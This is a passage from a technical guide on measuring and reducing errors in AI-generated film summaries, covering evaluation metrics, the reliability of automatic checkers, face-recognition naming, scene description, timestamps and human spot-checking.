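A different model then filters the questions in two steps. It drops questions it can answer without the video or the summary, because they are too easy. It also drops questions it can't answer even with the right material, because they are probably unclear.

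The first filter loses some good questions by chance, since a model that guesses will get half of the yes-or-no questions right. For factuality questions, the second filter has to use the summary as the right material. If the tester uses the video instead, the filter would drop questions based on invented events as unclear, which would hide the hallucinations.

Each of the three scores is the share of the remaining questions with a correct answer, and the final score is their average:

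QEVA = (coverage + factuality + chronology) ÷ 3

If a summary gets 5 of 8 coverage questions right, 6 of 8 factuality questions and 4 of 5 chronology questions, its score is (0.625 + 0.75 + 0.80) ÷ 3, or 0.725.

The three scores overlap. If a summary leaves out Tom's confession, readers can't tell from it whether the argument came first, so the omission can lower both the coverage and chronology scores. The factuality score covers only a sample of the claims. It uses one question for each of ten categories, such as actions, colours and emotions, so the questions could easily miss the single invented event in a 40-claim summary. Under the coverage instructions, the model must also avoid questions that depend on detailed visual cues, so the coverage score is a poor test for silent action.

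Jung and Kim tested the method on 800 summaries of 200 videos averaging about 15 minutes. Each of four models summarized every video once. They recruited 20 students to rate the summaries from 1 to 5 for coverage, factuality and chronology, with two students rating each summary.

They compared the scores with these ratings using Kendall's tau-b, which measures how often two rankings put a pair of summaries in the same order. It is 1 when the rankings always agree, 0 when they agree no more often than chance, and −1 when they always disagree. Ignoring ties, a value of 0.65 means the rankings agree on about 82% of pairs.

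| Agreement with people (tau-b) | All summaries | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B | Video-LLaVA-7B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QEVA | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.15 | 0.43 |
| Video model as a direct judge | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| METEOR, an overlap score that also accepts synonyms | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.34 |

QEVA agreed with people best across all the summaries, but its correlation fell to between 0.15 and 0.45 when only one model's summaries were compared. Jung and Kim explain only the lowest figure, which was for Video-LLaVA. Its summaries were short and poor, so it was hard to write meaningful questions about them.

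The general fall in correlation is probably due to the smaller differences between summaries by the same model. With four models and equal numbers of summaries from each, about three-quarters of all pairs come from two different models. If people always preferred one model's summaries to another's, a score that put the models in the right order but ranked each model's own summaries at random could still reach a correlation of about 0.75. The published figures imply a correlation of very roughly 0.74 for pairs from different models, compared with an average of 0.36 for pairs from the same model. Within a single model, QEVA was only slightly ahead of METEOR, which averaged 0.30.

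Even these differences are uncertain because the correlations may not use all 800 summaries. Under another correlation measure, Spearman's, ROUGE-L scores 0.157 with a p-value of 0.164. A sample of 80 would give that p-value, while a sample of 800 would give one below 0.0001. If the sample was 80, perhaps 20 summaries came from each model, and the margin of error on each single-model figure would be about ±0.3. The difference between QEVA's 0.65 and the direct judge's 0.54 could then also be partly due to chance.

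Both of QEVA's main models date from 2024, and newer ones might write better questions. The method saves the work of making a reference record, so it is useful for roughly comparing several models on many videos. It is less suitable for testing whether a new prompt has improved one model's summaries. Claim-based precision and recall on the same set of films work better for that, since the tester can also see which claims changed.

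## How far an automatic checker can be trusted

A judge model can save the hours it takes to check a summary claim by claim, but it has to follow the film, which the summariser may have failed to do. Suppose a model missed the shot of Anna at the stove, believed Tom's false confession and wrote that Tom burned the letter. A second model given the same frames and dialogue will probably approve the claim, because its input also lacks that shot and includes the confession.

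### Watching the film or reading a record

A checker does have one advantage over a summariser, which is that it knows what to look for. Given the claim "Tom burns the letter", it can search for scenes with Tom, a letter or a fire and load many more frames from them. It can also ignore the video and compare the claim with a scene record that people have made. Each source of evidence leaves different errors undetected:

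| What the checker uses | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The summariser's own frames and dialogue | Slips in writing or condensing | Shots between the frames, and faces or actions that both models misread |
| Extra frames from the relevant scenes | Many of the missed shots as well | Misread faces and actions, and scenes it fails to find |
| A scene record made by people | Errors about anything in the record | Errors about anything the record omits or gets wrong |
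| Subtitles or a published plot summary | Contradictions of the dialogue or main plot | Most silent action, and lies that the text doesn't expose |

A checker with a good record doesn't have to recognise faces and actions, but it can still misread the record. To build LF-VideoQA, the benchmark about what film characters know and believe, Shaar and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol draft claims about films, compare each one with the screenplay, and remove or rewrite any that the screenplay didn't fully support. Two people then assessed 494 of the remaining claims. Both people judged the same 80.4% to be factually supported, so at least one of them did not endorse about a fifth. Some of those may still be correct, since the two people often disagreed, but the model left many doubtful claims even with the full text available.

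A checker that compares claims with a record of the film should be able to mark a claim as "not in the record", so that a person can check it against the film itself.

### MF2: true and false claims about whole films

The closest published test of a checker's job is MF2 (Movie Facts and Fibs), which Zaranis, Farinhas and colleagues presented at the ICLR 2026 conference. The current version of their paper, *How Well Do Vision-Language Models Understand Movies?* (2025), describes 868 pairs of claims about 53 public-domain films, each 50 to 170 minutes long. The annotators watched each film, wrote true claims about memorable parts of the story, and changed as few words as possible in each to make a plausible false one. For the film about the letter, a pair could be "Anna burns the letter" and "Tom burns the letter".

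As in OmniHalluc-L, claims are scored in pairs. The model judges each claim separately and must get both right, so guessing would score 25%. A model that rejected every claim would judge half of them correctly but get no pairs right.

| Pairs judged correctly (%) | Silent frames | Subtitles | Frames and subtitles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.9 | 58.9 | 63.8 |
| InternVL3-78B | 22.1 | 49.0 | 51.3 |
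| GPT-4o | 19.5 | 48.8 | 49.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 19.2 | 33.5 | 43.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31.5 | 42.3 | 39.7 |

People who watched the films with sound got 84.1% of pairs and 90.5% of individual claims right. They answered without notes or rewatching, so someone who can return to the scene should do better. Nobody measured how well people would do without the picture.

A checker's detection rate (the share of false claims it flags) and false-alarm rate (the share of true claims it flags) are more useful than its share of correct pairs. With frames and subtitles, Gemini 2.5 Pro detected 87.3% of the false claims but also flagged 27.8% of the true ones. With silent frames alone, it still detected 81.5% of the false claims, but it flagged 52.6% of the true ones. Much of its apparent skill at detecting false claims therefore came from rejecting claims in general. The published percentages imply that,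 even with subtitles, it rejected both claims in 23.5% of pairs and accepted both in 8.4%.

Sparse frames may explain part of this. In the first version of the study, *Movie Facts and Fibs (MF2)* (2025), Gemini received 120 frames per film, or one every 44 seconds on average. For about 100 pairs, annotators had marked the part of the film that settled the question. When the frames came only from that part, Gemini's score with subtitles rose from 59.4% to 74.0%, and InternVL3-78B's rose from 49.5% to 66.0%. All six models in this test improved when they also had subtitles. An automatic checker would have to find the right scene itself, so it would probably gain less.

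The study also shows that a short plot summary is a poor reference. With only the film's Wikipedia synopsis, Gemini got 27.9% of pairs right, barely better than guessing. With only the title and year it got 45.4%, more than with silent frames from the film, even though the researchers chose films with few online reviews. Memory of a film can therefore inflate a checker's score as well as a summariser's.

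The current version of MF2 adds newer open models such as Qwen3-VL, but no commercial model more recent than Gemini 2.5 Pro. The GPT-6 and Gemini 4 families may do much better. Even testing them on MF2 wouldn't show how well they would check a summary, because people wrote its false claims. A model's own errors might be harder for a similar model to detect.

### LongNovel: checking without pictures

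Checking is also difficult when the source is text, so better vision alone won't make a checker reliable. *LongNovel* (August 2026) tests whether models can tell if a summary of a novel contains errors. The source texts are in Chinese and English and range from about 16,000 to 100,000 tokens. Half of the 600 summaries in the test set contain errors.

Language models wrote some of the faulty summaries. Others were written by people, and a model then inserted errors of up to three types. The eight possible types include wrong characters, numbers, relationships, order and causes, as well as invented events. The checker reads the source and the summary and scores their consistency from 0 to 5. A summary that scores 2 or less counts as flagged.

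| Checker | Faulty summaries flagged, 16,000 tokens | Sound summaries flagged, 16,000 tokens | Faulty summaries flagged, 100,000 tokens | Sound summaries flagged, 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 73% | 16% | 82% | 16% |
| GPT-5.2-chat | 77% | 20% | 78% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75% | 24% | 68% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 58% | 7% | 36% | 2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 20% | 2% | 32% | 16% |
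| Majority vote of the first three | 80% | 16% | 84% | 20% |

The percentages for the longest texts come from only 50 faulty and 50 sound summaries, so small differences mean little. All these models are older than the GPT-6 family. Still, the best of them missed roughly a fifth of the faulty summaries, even though they worked only from text and did not have to recognise faces or catch every relevant frame.

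These rates also overstate the checkers' accuracy, because a checker gets credit for flagging a faulty summary even if it objects to the wrong sentence. The researchers separately counted how often each checker identified the actual error. GPT-5.2-chat identified 82.8% of the wrong numbers but only 36.3% of the errors in the order of events. A checker with a high overall detection rate can therefore still miss most errors of a particular type.

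DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave full marks to a summary that said an emperor sent 70,000 troops against a rebellion. In the novel, he leads 40,000 troops against the rebels, and a separate force of 70,000 has already left for another war. The model probably missed the error because the number 70,000 appears in the text. GLM-4 made the opposite mistake, reporting errors in correct sentences and offering "corrections" identical to the originals. Models also flagged harmless paraphrases and the omission of minor details.

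Small changes to the procedure had large effects. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 received the summary before a 64,000-token text instead of after it, its detection rate fell from 74% to 56% and its false-alarm rate rose from 38% to 76%. Splitting the summary into short pieces, and passing it only if every piece passed, raised GPT-5.2-chat's detection rate at that length from 80% to 86% with little change in false alarms. The same method made DeepSeek-V3 flag 84% of the sound summaries, up from 2%. Each extra piece adds another chance of a false alarm, so a checker with a low false-alarm rate on single claims can still reject nearly every summary.

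### Mistakes that models share

Adding more checkers helps only if they make different mistakes. In *LongNovel*, the majority vote did not do significantly better than DeepSeek-V4-Flash alone on the longer texts. This is partly because the other two models were weaker, but the published rates also suggest that the three made some of the same mistakes. If their errors were independent, the majority vote would have a detection rate of about 86% and a false-alarm rate of about 15% across all four text lengths. The actual rates were 82% and 18%. The gap is small, but it suggests that some summaries are hard for all three models.

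In *Humanity's First Exam*, published in November 2026, Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions use text and still images rather than film. They come in groups of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times.

Mistakes in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers. The most common causes were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). Claude Fable 5.2 assigned these causes, and people only spot-checked them. But when Gemini 4 Carbon repeated the work, it gave the same cause in 84% of cases.

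The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. On average, they had only an 85.8% chance of getting all four variants right on four tries each. Some of that drop is expected, since 16 answers leave more room for a mistake than one. For someone checking a film, it matters more whether a model repeats the same mistake. GPT-6.2 Astra failed 2.2% of single tries, and for 2.1% of questions it would fail four tries in a row, so asking again would rarely have exposed its mistakes. For Gemini 4 Carbon, the corresponding figures were 4.4% and 3.0%.

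Different models also tended to fail the same questions. In groups where at least three models failed, the hardest variant accounted for 61% of the failures on average, compared with 43% if each model's failures had been spread randomly across the variants. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. The study doesn't report how often models gave the same wrong answer, but two checkers that can only answer "true" or "false" always agree when both are wrong about a claim.

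More reasoning did little to improve perception. When Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort was reduced from high to low, its score for getting every variant right on every try fell by 42 percentage points on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but by only three on visual ones. If a checker has mistaken the woman at the stove for Ruth, asking it to reason more may only produce a better argument that she is Ruth.

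Kelly and colleagues chose questions that had already made at least one model fail, so their error rates don't apply to ordinary images, let alone films. The repeated and shared failures are still a good reason to give a checker different evidence, such as closer frames or a human-made record, instead of showing several models the same frames.

### Planting errors to test a checker

None of these studies shows how well a user's own checker works on their own films. The user can measure this by planting known errors in correct claims and counting how many the checker finds.

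1. Collect claims that people have confirmed against several films. Leave some unchanged to measure false alarms.
2. Alter the others, one error at a time. Change as little as possible, and keep the false version plausible. Use characters from the same scene for wrong names, because those are harder to reject than people who were absent.
3. Give the checker each claim in a separate conversation, with the same material it will have in real use. If it sees a true claim and its false version together, it can compare them instead of checking the film.
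4. Count a detection only if the checker identifies the planted error. Report the detection rate for each type and the false-alarm rate for the unchanged claims.

For the film about the letter, the planted errors could look like this:

| Type | Correct claim | Planted error |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong person | Tom tells Ruth that he burned the letter. | Tom tells Mr Hale that he burned the letter. |
| Reversed roles | Ruth tells Anna to sit down. | Anna tells Ruth to sit down. |
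| Invented event | (none) | Ruth hides the rent money under the stairs. |
| Mixed event | Anna burns the letter after Mr Hale leaves. | Anna burns the letter while Tom confesses to Ruth. |
| Wrong order or cause | Anna takes the letter before she argues with Mr Hale. | Anna takes the letter after she argues with Mr Hale. |
| Wrong setting or time | Anna burns the letter in the evening. | Anna burns the letter in the morning. |
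| Unsupported motive | Tom lies to protect Anna. | Tom lies because he is afraid of Mr Hale. |
| Omission | Anna burns the letter. | (sentence deleted) |

Omissions need a separate test because there is no false claim to judge. The checker has to read the whole summary and list the critical events that are missing.

Both rates are necessary. Pennec and colleagues' visual-fact classifier, for instance, was usually right when it labelled a fact visual but missed about half of the visual facts. The number of planted errors matters too. If a checker finds 27 of 30 wrong-person errors, its detection rate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 74% to 97%. If it finds 90 of 100, the rate is the same but the interval narrows to between 83% and 94%.

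Planted errors can't reveal the mistakes that a checker shares with the summariser, because the summariser didn't make the planted errors. So the tester also needs a sample of claims from real summaries, which two people independently check against the film and label as right or wrong. The sample has to include claims that the checker approved, because people who review only the flagged claims won't find the errors it missed. If 5% of claims are wrong, a sample needs about 600 claims to contain 30 errors.

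A checker might detect 90% of planted wrong-person errors but only 50% of real ones. That difference would suggest that the checker makes some of the same mistakes as the summarising model, although the real errors could also be subtler. The tester should compare the two rates separately for each summarising model, since results pooled across models can be misleading, as QEVA's correlations were.

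The two people will sometimes disagree, so the tester should publish their agreement before they discuss and settle the differences. A plain percentage can be misleading when most claims are true. Suppose two people label 100 claims and each marks five as false, but they agree on only two of those five. They agree on 94 claims in total. Two people who each marked five claims at random would agree on about 90.5. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

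Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement corrected for chance is (0.94 − 0.905) ÷ 0.095 here, or about 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Shaar and colleagues had a similar problem with LF-VideoQA. Their two assessors agreed on 80.6% to 96.6% of judgements, depending on the question, but agreement was limited after correcting for chance.

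In *LongNovel*, two people who checked 204 summaries reached an agreement of 0.902 on whether a summary contained errors. They could compare a faulty version with a sound one side by side, which is easier than judging a single summary. They disagreed most about errors in the order of events (kappa 0.82), which were also the hardest for GPT-5.2-chat.

### How to use the flags

Suppose a checker catches 90% of false claims and wrongly flags 10% of true ones. If it reviews 100 claims, 5 of which are false, it flags on average 4.5 false claims and 9.5 true ones. Only about a third of its 14 flags are correct, because true claims far outnumber false ones.

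| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | False claims flagged (of 5) | True claims flagged (of 95) | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 4.5 | 9.5 | 32% |
| 90% | 1% | 4.5 | 1 | 83% |
| 50% | 10% | 2.5 | 9.5 | 21% |
| 87.3% (Gemini 2.5 Pro on MF2) | 27.8% | 4.4 | 26.4 | 14% |

The checker in the first row is still useful for choosing which claims a person should review. Someone who reviews its 14 flags will find 4.5 of the 5 errors on average, with far less work than checking all 100 claims. Only about 0.6% of the 86 claims it approves are false. If the checker detects only 50% of the summariser's own mistakes, as in the third row, someone who reviews only the flags will miss half of them.

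Automatically deleting every claim this checker flags would work poorly, because it would remove about two true claims for every false one, and some of the true claims could describe critical events. Requiring a summary to have no flags wouldn't work either. If false alarms were independent, an error-free summary with 40 claims would pass only 1.5% of the time.

The flags also can't serve directly as an error rate, since 14% of the claims have a flag but only 5% are false. If the tester knows both of the checker's rates, they can correct for this:

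Error rate = (share of claims flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

In the example, the corrected error rate is (0.14 − 0.10) ÷ (0.90 − 0.10), or 5%. The correction is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If the tester measured that rate on only 100 true claims, a result of 10% has a confidence interval of about 6% to 17%, and the corrected error rate could be from zero to about 10%. With 1,000 true claims, the corrected rate would be between roughly 3% and 7%.

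## Producing a summary with fewer errors

Giving the model better information and making sure that information reaches the final summary can prevent some errors. The procedure below suits the scene-by-scene design best, but most of its steps also work when one model receives the whole film.

| Step | Error it addresses | Error it can add |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the cast | Wrong person | Wrong names wherever face recognition fails |
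| 2. Divide the film into scenes | Mixed event | An action cut in half |
| 3. Describe each scene with its dialogue | Omission of silent action | Actions guessed from a still |
| 4. Merge the descriptions in stages | Omission of events from the middle of the film | Lost details and misread pronouns |
| 5. Ask for visible events | Omission of visual facts | Irrelevant or unsupported details |
| 6. Attach times | None directly, but errors become easier to find | Wrong times |
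| 7. Have a person check the claims that carry the plot | Critical errors | Too much trust in the claims nobody checked |

### Naming the cast with MovieTeller

In February 2026, Li and colleagues published a direct test of the first step. Their system, MovieTeller, works like this:

1. The researchers collect two photographs of each main actor, one from the film and one publicity picture.
2. Software cuts the film wherever the picture changes sharply and takes one frame from each scene, rejecting frames that are too dark or too uniform.
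3. Face recognition software compares each face in the frame with the photographs. It assigns the name of the closest match, provided the similarity passes a threshold.
4. A model receives the frame, the names, and the coordinates of a box around each named face. It then describes the scene.
5. The model condenses groups of descriptions into chapter summaries and combines those into a synopsis.

Li's group ran it on 100 feature films, more than 10,000 minutes in all, from seven genres and three decades. They compared the full system with two reduced versions, one that gave the model no names and one that gave it names without positions. They repeated the test with three open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters.

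Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the synopses from 1 to 5 on four qualities. People also chose the best of the three versions for a sample of 50 summaries. These are the results for InternVL3-8B:

| Measure | No names | Names only | Names and positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity consistency | 1.75 | 3.67 | 3.80 |
| Faithfulness to the plot | 2.51 | 3.22 | 3.34 |
| Coherence | 2.20 | 2.26 | 2.50 |
| Conciseness | 2.21 | 2.38 | 2.44 |
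| Average of the four | 2.17 | 2.88 | 3.02 |
| People's first choice | 4% | 42% | 54% |

Identity consistency rose by 2.05 points, and 1.92 of those came from the names alone. With InternVL3, people preferred the full system by 54% to 42%, but that is probably 27 choices against 21, a gap that could easily be chance. The preference was stronger with the other two models, at 60% for Qwen2.5-VL and 62% for WeThink.

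The rise in the identity score from 1.75 to 3.80 may partly reflect the model naming more characters, rather than confusing fewer of them. MovieTeller uses neither the soundtrack nor subtitles, so without face recognition the model had almost no way to learn a name. The score also covers completeness, so a synopsis about "a calm and decisive detective" loses points for leaving out his name. Since no version received any dialogue, the study can't show how much face recognition would add to an ordinary transcript.

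The scores are also rough because the judge, Gemini, worked from the film's title and its own memory of the plot. It could miss an error about a scene that nobody discusses online.

One of the published examples, a synopsis of the Chinese mystery *The Bullet Vanishes*, has the wrong story even though the characters' names are correct. In the reference synopsis, the detective Song Donglu discovers that his partner, Guo Zhui, is behind a series of murders at an arsenal, and Guo kills himself. In MovieTeller's version, the two men investigate "domestic violence cases" and defeat the villains together. This version omits Guo's guilt and invents the ending.

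### Why names mattered less in the soap operas

When Pennec and colleagues removed character names from the visual descriptions in their soap-opera pipeline, the share of all reference facts that the summaries included fell only from 43.5% to 42.1%.

The main reason is probably that their transcripts name every speaker, so the summarising model could usually infer from nearby lines whom a description was about. MovieTeller's model had no such lines.

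The soap-opera score also measures only recall. If a summary says in one place that Anna burned the letter and in another that Ruth did, it gets full credit for the true claim and loses nothing for the false one. A recall score is lower when a summary gives only the wrong name, so it detects some character confusion, but it misses many of the errors that MovieTeller's identity score was meant to capture.

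A third possibility is that the naming step was unreliable. Pennec's group asked the model to name people using the video, sound and transcript, without photographs. In 174 clips, 77.4% of the characters named by either the model or a human annotator were named by both. Removing this step therefore removed some wrong names along with the right ones.

Together, the two results suggest that face recognition helps most when the model has no other source of names, and least when a person has already labelled the speakers. Ordinary subtitles, which neither study tested, fall somewhere in between. The photographs still seem worth having for silent scenes with several people, where nearby dialogue may suggest the wrong character.

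### When face recognition fails

A face recognition error is worse than an ordinary guess because the next model receives it as fact. MovieTeller's prompt lists each character and the position of the face, but not how good the match was.

The similarity threshold controls how often the software gives a character the wrong name. Suppose the producer has photographs of Anna, Ruth and Tom but not of their landlord, Mr Hale. Mr Hale looks most like Tom, with a similarity of 0.38. At a threshold of 0.35, the software calls him Tom. At 0.45 it leaves him unnamed, but it also leaves Anna unnamed in a shot where she is half turned away at the stove and scores only 0.41. The higher threshold is usually the better choice, because a later step can still identify an unnamed character, whereas nothing marks a wrong name as an error.

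Some films need extra preparation:

| Problem | Likely result | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Masks, helmets or faces turned away | No name, or a weak match to the wrong person | Carry the name over from a clearer frame of the same shot |
| Ageing or heavy make-up | One character becomes two | Add stills of each appearance |
| Different actors playing one character as a child and an adult | One character becomes two | Put both actors' pictures under one name |
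| Twins played by one actor, or a lookalike | Two characters become one | Label those scenes by hand |
| Stunt doubles | The character disappears during the action | Use the shots just before and after |
| Animation | The software finds no face, and photographs of the voice actors are useless | Use pictures of the drawn characters and check the matches |
| Minor roles or missing cast photographs | No name, or the name of a main character | Take a still from a scene in which someone names the person |

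*ViSAGE* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an automatic version of the first remedy. The software follows each person from frame to frame, chooses the clearest view of their face, and uses it to name them even in frames where they are blurred or partly hidden. This would help identify Anna at the stove if the camera had shown her face a moment earlier, but not if she had her back to the camera throughout.

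### Dividing and describing the scenes

Cutting the film into scenes keeps events apart, because a model that sees only the kitchen scene can't mistakenly add Tom from another scene. The exact boundaries may matter less than expected. *Minimal Clips, Maximum Salience*, a December 2025 study of 200 films, tested whether scene boundaries helped a model find visually important moments, and clips that stayed within those boundaries did no better than clips cut every 20 seconds. The study didn't test whether fixed cuts make a model mix up events more often, so it makes sense to describe whole scenes and use short clips only to find important moments.

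Searching for the important clips first can save money. In the same study, a small model described every 20-second clip, about 354 per film, and Gemini 2.5 Flash picked the 25 whose descriptions seemed most important. A stronger model then described those 25 again, and software inserted the new descriptions into the transcript. The resulting summaries included about 21% of the visual facts, compared with 14.4% from the transcript alone and 15.4% with 25 random clips. Using 50 or 75 clips improved the results little or not at all, perhaps because every summary was limited to 1,000 words.

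Poor descriptions seem to be a bigger obstacle than poor choice of clips. When the researchers supplied the ideal clips, visual recall was only 22.4%. When they replaced the model's descriptions of those moments with the screenplay's, it rose to 32.8%. The comparison favours the screenplay, because the researchers had used it to decide which facts were visual, but the gap is large. Someone producing a summary on a limited budget should probably spend it on better descriptions of a few moments.

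The wording of the request affects what a description is good for. *Visual Agentic Memory* (2026), a system that builds searchable records of long videos, asks its model for short, objective lines that cover people, objects, actions and on-screen text, with an explicit time range. For a film, the request could be:

> Describe what happens between 00:39:40 and 00:41:40, using the frames and the dialogue. Write one action per line, with its time. Use a name only if it is on the list for this scene. Otherwise write "unidentified woman" or "unidentified man". Report what characters say as statements, not as facts. Do not give motives unless someone states them.

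The third and fourth sentences deal with wrong names, and the fifth deals with lies such as Tom's confession. None of this helps if the frames don't include the relevant shot. MovieTeller uses one frame per scene and would probably miss the burning letter, so a producer should take frames every few seconds, at least where nobody is speaking.

### Merging without losing the plot

Every merging stage can drop details. If a visual fact has a 90% chance of surviving each of three stages, it has a 73% chance of reaching the summary. Nath and colleagues also warn that mistakes can cascade through long chains of model calls, although they did not measure how often this happens.

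Chapter summaries were a way around small context windows and may no longer be necessary for a single film. Descriptions of all 117 scenes in the example film, at 150 words each, total about 18,000 words, which fits easily into the million-token window of a current model. The model can then read the kitchen scene and Tom's confession together. Merging by chapter is still useful for a whole season, or when a model keeps neglecting the middle of a film.

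When a film cuts between storylines, reordering the scenes before summarising them can reduce the jumps between events. An early television system by Mahon and Lapata did this. Reordering should make it harder to mix up two storylines, but it can also put events in the wrong order. Keeping each scene's number next to its description lets the model restore the original order.

Two rules for the descriptions prevent other merging errors. Names should replace pronouns, so that the summarising model can't attribute "she burns a letter" to the wrong woman. Actions that nobody mentions should carry a label such as "seen only", to show that they won't come up later in the dialogue.

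When requesting the final summary, the user should then ask explicitly for important visible actions. In Pennec's soap-opera test, omitting such a request removed more visual facts from the summary than omitting the video did. Asking for actions "that change what a character knows, has or decides" helps because a general request for visual detail also produces irrelevant details, such as descriptions of furniture.

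### Attaching times

A summary is much quicker to check if each statement comes with its time in the video. *LVSum* (Patel, Ozyildirim and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models can supply these times. Its benchmark, published in April, has 72 videos averaging 16 minutes, in 13 categories ranging from lectures to television shows. Up to ten people per video marked the important segments, described each one and rated its importance.

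Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-VL-235B did the same task with 96 evenly spaced frames and a timestamped transcript. The instructions limited the selected segments to 15% of the video. Gemini 2.5 Pro then rated from 1 to 5 how well the picture and sound in each segment matched its description.

| Source of the segments | Agreement with people on what is important (Kendall's tau) | Match between segment and description (1–5) | Share of the video selected |
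|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.134 | 3.88 | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.101 | 3.90 | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.089 | 4.32 | 12% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.064 | 3.90 | 56% |
| Random segments | 0.013 | 3.91 | 18% |

The agreement column measures whether a model chose the same moments as people did, not whether the time attached to a statement was correct. The match score comes closer to measuring that accuracy, but random segments scored as well as people's, so a score of 3.9 is no evidence of accurate times. Only Gemini's 4.32 stands out, and Gemini scored its own output.

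The share in the last column affects how long checking takes. For a 112-minute film, a checker would have to watch 13 minutes with Gemini, 34 with Opus and 63 with Qwen. A time range that covers half the film is of little use as a reference.

Qwen's summary of an episode of the cartoon *Courage the Cowardly Dog* placed one event almost three minutes late. In the human summary, Muriel gets sucked into a gramophone record at 3:02. Qwen's summary put this at 5:54, when Courage is already trying to get the record repaired. It also said that Courage found the record, which had actually hit another character's windscreen. Someone who went to the time given for that claim would have a good chance of noticing the wrong name.

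Timestamps save work even when some are wrong. Suppose someone is checking the ten claims that matter most to a film's plot. Watching one minute on either side of each timestamp takes 20 minutes. If three timestamps are wrong and the checker spends another ten minutes looking for each of those events, the total is 50 minutes, less than half the length of the film. If nothing near a timestamp resembles the claim, the event may be invented, or it may be elsewhere in the film.

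In a scene-by-scene system, the model doesn't have to estimate times because the software has a record of when each scene begins and ends. The model can cite "scene 41" and the software can convert that into a time. The model may still cite the wrong scene, but it can't invent a time. A producer who gives the whole film to one model has to rely on the model's estimates and should test a few before trusting the rest.

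### Remembering characters and searching again

Several systems from 2026 keep a record of each character while they process a video, then search the record or the footage again before answering a question. This could help film summaries handle characters who are named late and details whose importance only becomes clear later. So far, the published gains are for answering questions, not writing summaries.

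ViSAGE keeps the description of each event fixed but can change the name attached to it. In one example, an unidentified woman says at 0:19 that she studies programming. At 5:30 the system identifies her as Emma and adds her name to the earlier entry. When asked what Emma studies, a simpler system answered "linear algebra" because someone else had said she was good at it.

*CAM* stores characters, objects and their relationships as a network, and summarises a character or relationship once it has enough evidence. To answer a question, it can search the network, follow its links, re-examine part of the video or check the sound. *Homer* (Ji, Ye and colleagues, 2026) also links events by order and cause, so it can trace an event back to what led to it.

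| System and test | Accuracy | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| ViSAGE, videos filmed from a robot's viewpoint | 45.5% | 39.6% for Gemini 3 Pro with frames and a transcript |
| ViSAGE, web videos | 58.4% | 53.8% for the same |
| ViSAGE, long videos from Video-MME | 79.1% | 74.2% for the same |
| CAM, robot videos | 64.5% | 41.4% for an earlier memory system, M3-Agent |
| CAM, web videos | 69.3% | 58.1% for another, WorldMM |
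| Homer, robot, web and long videos | – | 5.5, 10.8 and 4.4 points above the best earlier agent |

The three systems can't be ranked from these figures, because each study set up its comparisons differently. For example, Gemini 3 Pro scored 39.6% on the robot videos in the ViSAGE study but 15.3% on the same benchmark in the CAM study. The comparisons within each study are more informative.

In the CAM study, rewatching the footage helped surprisingly little. CAM scored 56.5% when it could only search its records for similar text and 57.8% when it could also rewatch parts of the video, a gain of about 17 correct answers out of 1,276. Adding the other tools, such as following links between characters, raised the score to 64.5%. Shaar and colleagues found that Qwen3.6 did worse on film questions when it searched the film with tools than when it received the frames and subtitles directly.

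Correcting names later looks more useful for summaries. When Zhao and colleagues removed the part of ViSAGE that carries names backwards and forwards, accuracy on the robot videos fell by 4.7 points, the largest drop from removing any one part. The full system also attributed actions to the wrong person 54.3% less often than a baseline and produced 31.0% fewer hallucinations about objects and events. Some of that improvement came from declining to answer more than three times as often. In a summary, the equivalent would be to write "an unidentified woman" or leave out an uncertain claim.

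ViSAGE tracks only people, so it would treat the letter as background. It also uses about 26,000 tokens and a minute of processing for every 30 seconds of video. A 112-minute film would take 5.8 million tokens and nearly four hours, about three times as much as describing each clip once.

A producer can try a cheaper version of the same idea. After the model drafts the summary, the producer turns each important claim into a question that doesn't contain the answer, such as "Who burns the letter?" A model then searches the scene descriptions and loads closer frames from any scene that mentions a letter, paper or fire. If the answer is Anna and the draft says Tom, a person should check the scene. Nobody has published a measurement of how many errors this removes from film summaries.

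### What the person should check

A person with 20 minutes to check a summary should check the claims where an error would be critical, starting with the ending. Checking the end of *The Bullet Vanishes* would have exposed the invented alliance between the detective and the murderer. Claims that rest on a silent shot or on one character's word are also worth checking, as are claims about characters the model tends to confuse.

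The person should also read the actions labelled "seen only" and check whether the summary omits any that matter. This takes a few minutes and can catch omissions that checking the summary's own claims cannot reveal. It works only for actions included in the scene descriptions, so for an important film it is worth watching the long silent passages at double speed as well.

Correcting one claim can make others wrong. If someone changes "Tom burns the letter" to "Anna burns the letter", the next sentence may still read "Tom admits to Ruth what he did". That sentence now has to say that Tom takes the blame for Anna, and any later mention of his guilt has to change too.
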